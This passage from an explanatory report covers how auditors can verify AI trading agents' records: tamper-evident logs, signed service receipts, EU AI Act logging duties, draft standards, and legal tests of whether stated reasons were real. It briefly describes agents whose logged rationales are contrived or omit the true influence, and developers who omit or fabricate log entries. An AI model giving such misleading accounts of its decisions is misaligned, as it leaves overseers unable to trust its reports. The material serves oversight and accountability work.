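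Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second log. When three people read each record, the majority identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones.

The formal model in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, so it covers the omissions in Dai and colleagues' experiment but not the fabrications. To make a bad citation pass the check, a developer would probably have to fabricate something, such as by adding the article to the saved input of call 7. Comparing the saved input with an outside copy would expose the addition.

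The model provider is a natural source for such a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside log exactly. But a provider receives only what the program sends, so if the program had changed the article's figures first, the provider's copy would contain the false figures too. The auditor would then need the search service's record of what it returned.

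In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt and publish it in encrypted form in a public log. For the trade, the search service would sign a receipt for the article it returned, and the broker would sign one for the order it received. The log's own time determines whether a service's signing key was valid, so someone who steals a key can't backdate receipts. An action that calls no participating service leaves no receipt, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have little reason to take part.

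### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, which reproduces the law, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes to the system, and to monitoring it in use. The article does not require anyone to keep the text a model read. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These contents include the reference database and the input that led to a match, which would allow a limited check of availability.

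These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley lists employment, education, law enforcement and credit among the stand-alone uses. Share trading is not one of them, so Article 12 probably wouldn't cover the agent in the example.

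Where the duties apply, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The log could therefore be gone if a dispute starts a year later.

Two standards should add detail. One of them, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date, about six months before the first duties apply. For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A trading agent could meet that definition while citing articles that had no effect on its trades.

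The draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems generally. Zhao reports that the standard had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026. It sets common requirements for logging events, but a log can be used for an availability check only if the provider chooses to record the model's full inputs.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several drafts on agents' records, none of which creates a legal duty. A September 2026 draft on agent identity, known as AIMS, requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao points out that its seven minimum fields include the action requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A minimal record of the trade might therefore show an order without the number of shares, and it need not contain the article. Other drafts cover a hash-chained log format, signed receipts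 and trading records, and some require a system to save its record before it answers.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, comes closer to what the tests need. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the model, its settings, inputs, outputs, tool results, and start and end times. Developers have to turn on the recording of message text, because the text may be sensitive. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that such tools rely on the operator's cooperation and that the operator can edit the logs, so the logs don't settle a dispute with the operator.

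Trading firms already follow clock rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Members of trading venues must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading. These rules would make the order's timestamp precise, but they don't cover when the news arrived.

| Rule or standard | Status | Enough for an availability check? | Enough for a replay? |
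|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, not yet applicable | Only if the provider chooses to log inputs | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft | Not by its definition of traceability | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in September 2026 | Depends on the events the provider logs | Not by itself |
| AIMS | Early IETF draft | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry | In use | Yes, with message text turned on | Mostly, but the state of the tools may be missing |
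| MiFID II clock rules | In force | Only for the time of the order | No |

Under some recent international guidance, agent developers should record more, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A program can save a rejected plan if the model wrote it down, but finding an influence takes further runs. Asking the agent what influenced it would only add another self-report to the log. To record influence, a developer could run removal tests on a sample of decisions and store the results with the original records.

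### Reasons given at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that it could judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency had given when it acted. Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while it was reorganizing, and the SEC denied them the benefit of those purchases, relying on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Court found that those decisions did not support the order, and it would not uphold the order on the other justifications the SEC's lawyers offered.

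An auditor can apply the same rule to an agent by testing the rationale it logged with the order. If the agent offers a better reason a week later, that reason is a new claim, dated from when the agent wrote it.

The *Chenery* rule determines which reasons a court examines, but it doesn't test whether they drove the decision. After the case went back to the SEC, the agency reached the same result for new reasons based on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in 1947.

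In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court did examine whether the stated reason was the real one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said he was responding to a Justice Department request for data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department sent its request in December 2017 and Ross announced his decision the following March, so a check of those two dates would find nothing wrong.

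Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office in early 2017, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. The record the government first supplied lacked much of this evidence, which emerged only when the parties added thousands of pages. In the trading example, the equivalent evidence would be the calls before the search, which might show that the agent had already decided to buy.

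The Court also held that judges can't reject a stated reason merely because an official had other, unstated reasons. That rule would be too lenient for an auditor of the trade, because an uncited influence may have been the main cause of the decision.

### The cost of keeping the evidence

Saving each record to disk before an agent acts takes time. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the slowdown on a single computer. The system handled about 27,193 requests per second when it left records in temporary memory, but only about 242 when it waited for each one to reach the disk. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that places an order every few minutes, but a service that handles thousands of agents might have to divide the work among several logs.

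The storage needed depends on how the developer saves the agent's inputs, because each input usually repeats everything from earlier calls. If each of 20 calls adds 20 kilobytes, saving every input in full takes 4.2 megabytes. Saving each new piece once, with a list of the pieces in each input, takes about 0.4 megabytes. Dai and colleagues' outside log needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. It took up 2.78 times their size because two of the programs rewrote their whole file at every step.

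Privacy and trade secrets are harder to protect because a replay needs the full input to call 7, including the customer's holdings and the developer's instructions. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with its own key, so a developer can open only the disputed records. The developer could also run the replay under an auditor's supervision instead of handing over the text. Destroying a record's key makes its contents unreadable without breaking the hash chain, which helps when the law requires deletion.

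Beshane warns that publishing only hashes does little to keep the hidden text secret when it has few possible values. If a hash covers only the words "buy 200 shares", anyone can compute the hashes for every order from 1 to 10,000 shares and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each logged text before hashing it can prevent this.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning text out of their log. They argue that it varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that contracts may forbid logging it. Leaving it out makes it harder to find out when the agent settled on the purchase, because forced answering requires the reasoning text so that it can be cut partway through. It also prevents an auditor from comparing the rationale with what the agent wrote beforehand. But an auditor can still check whether the article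 was in the input, and an investigator can still remove the article and rerun the decision, provided that the log includes any earlier reasoning that was part of that input.
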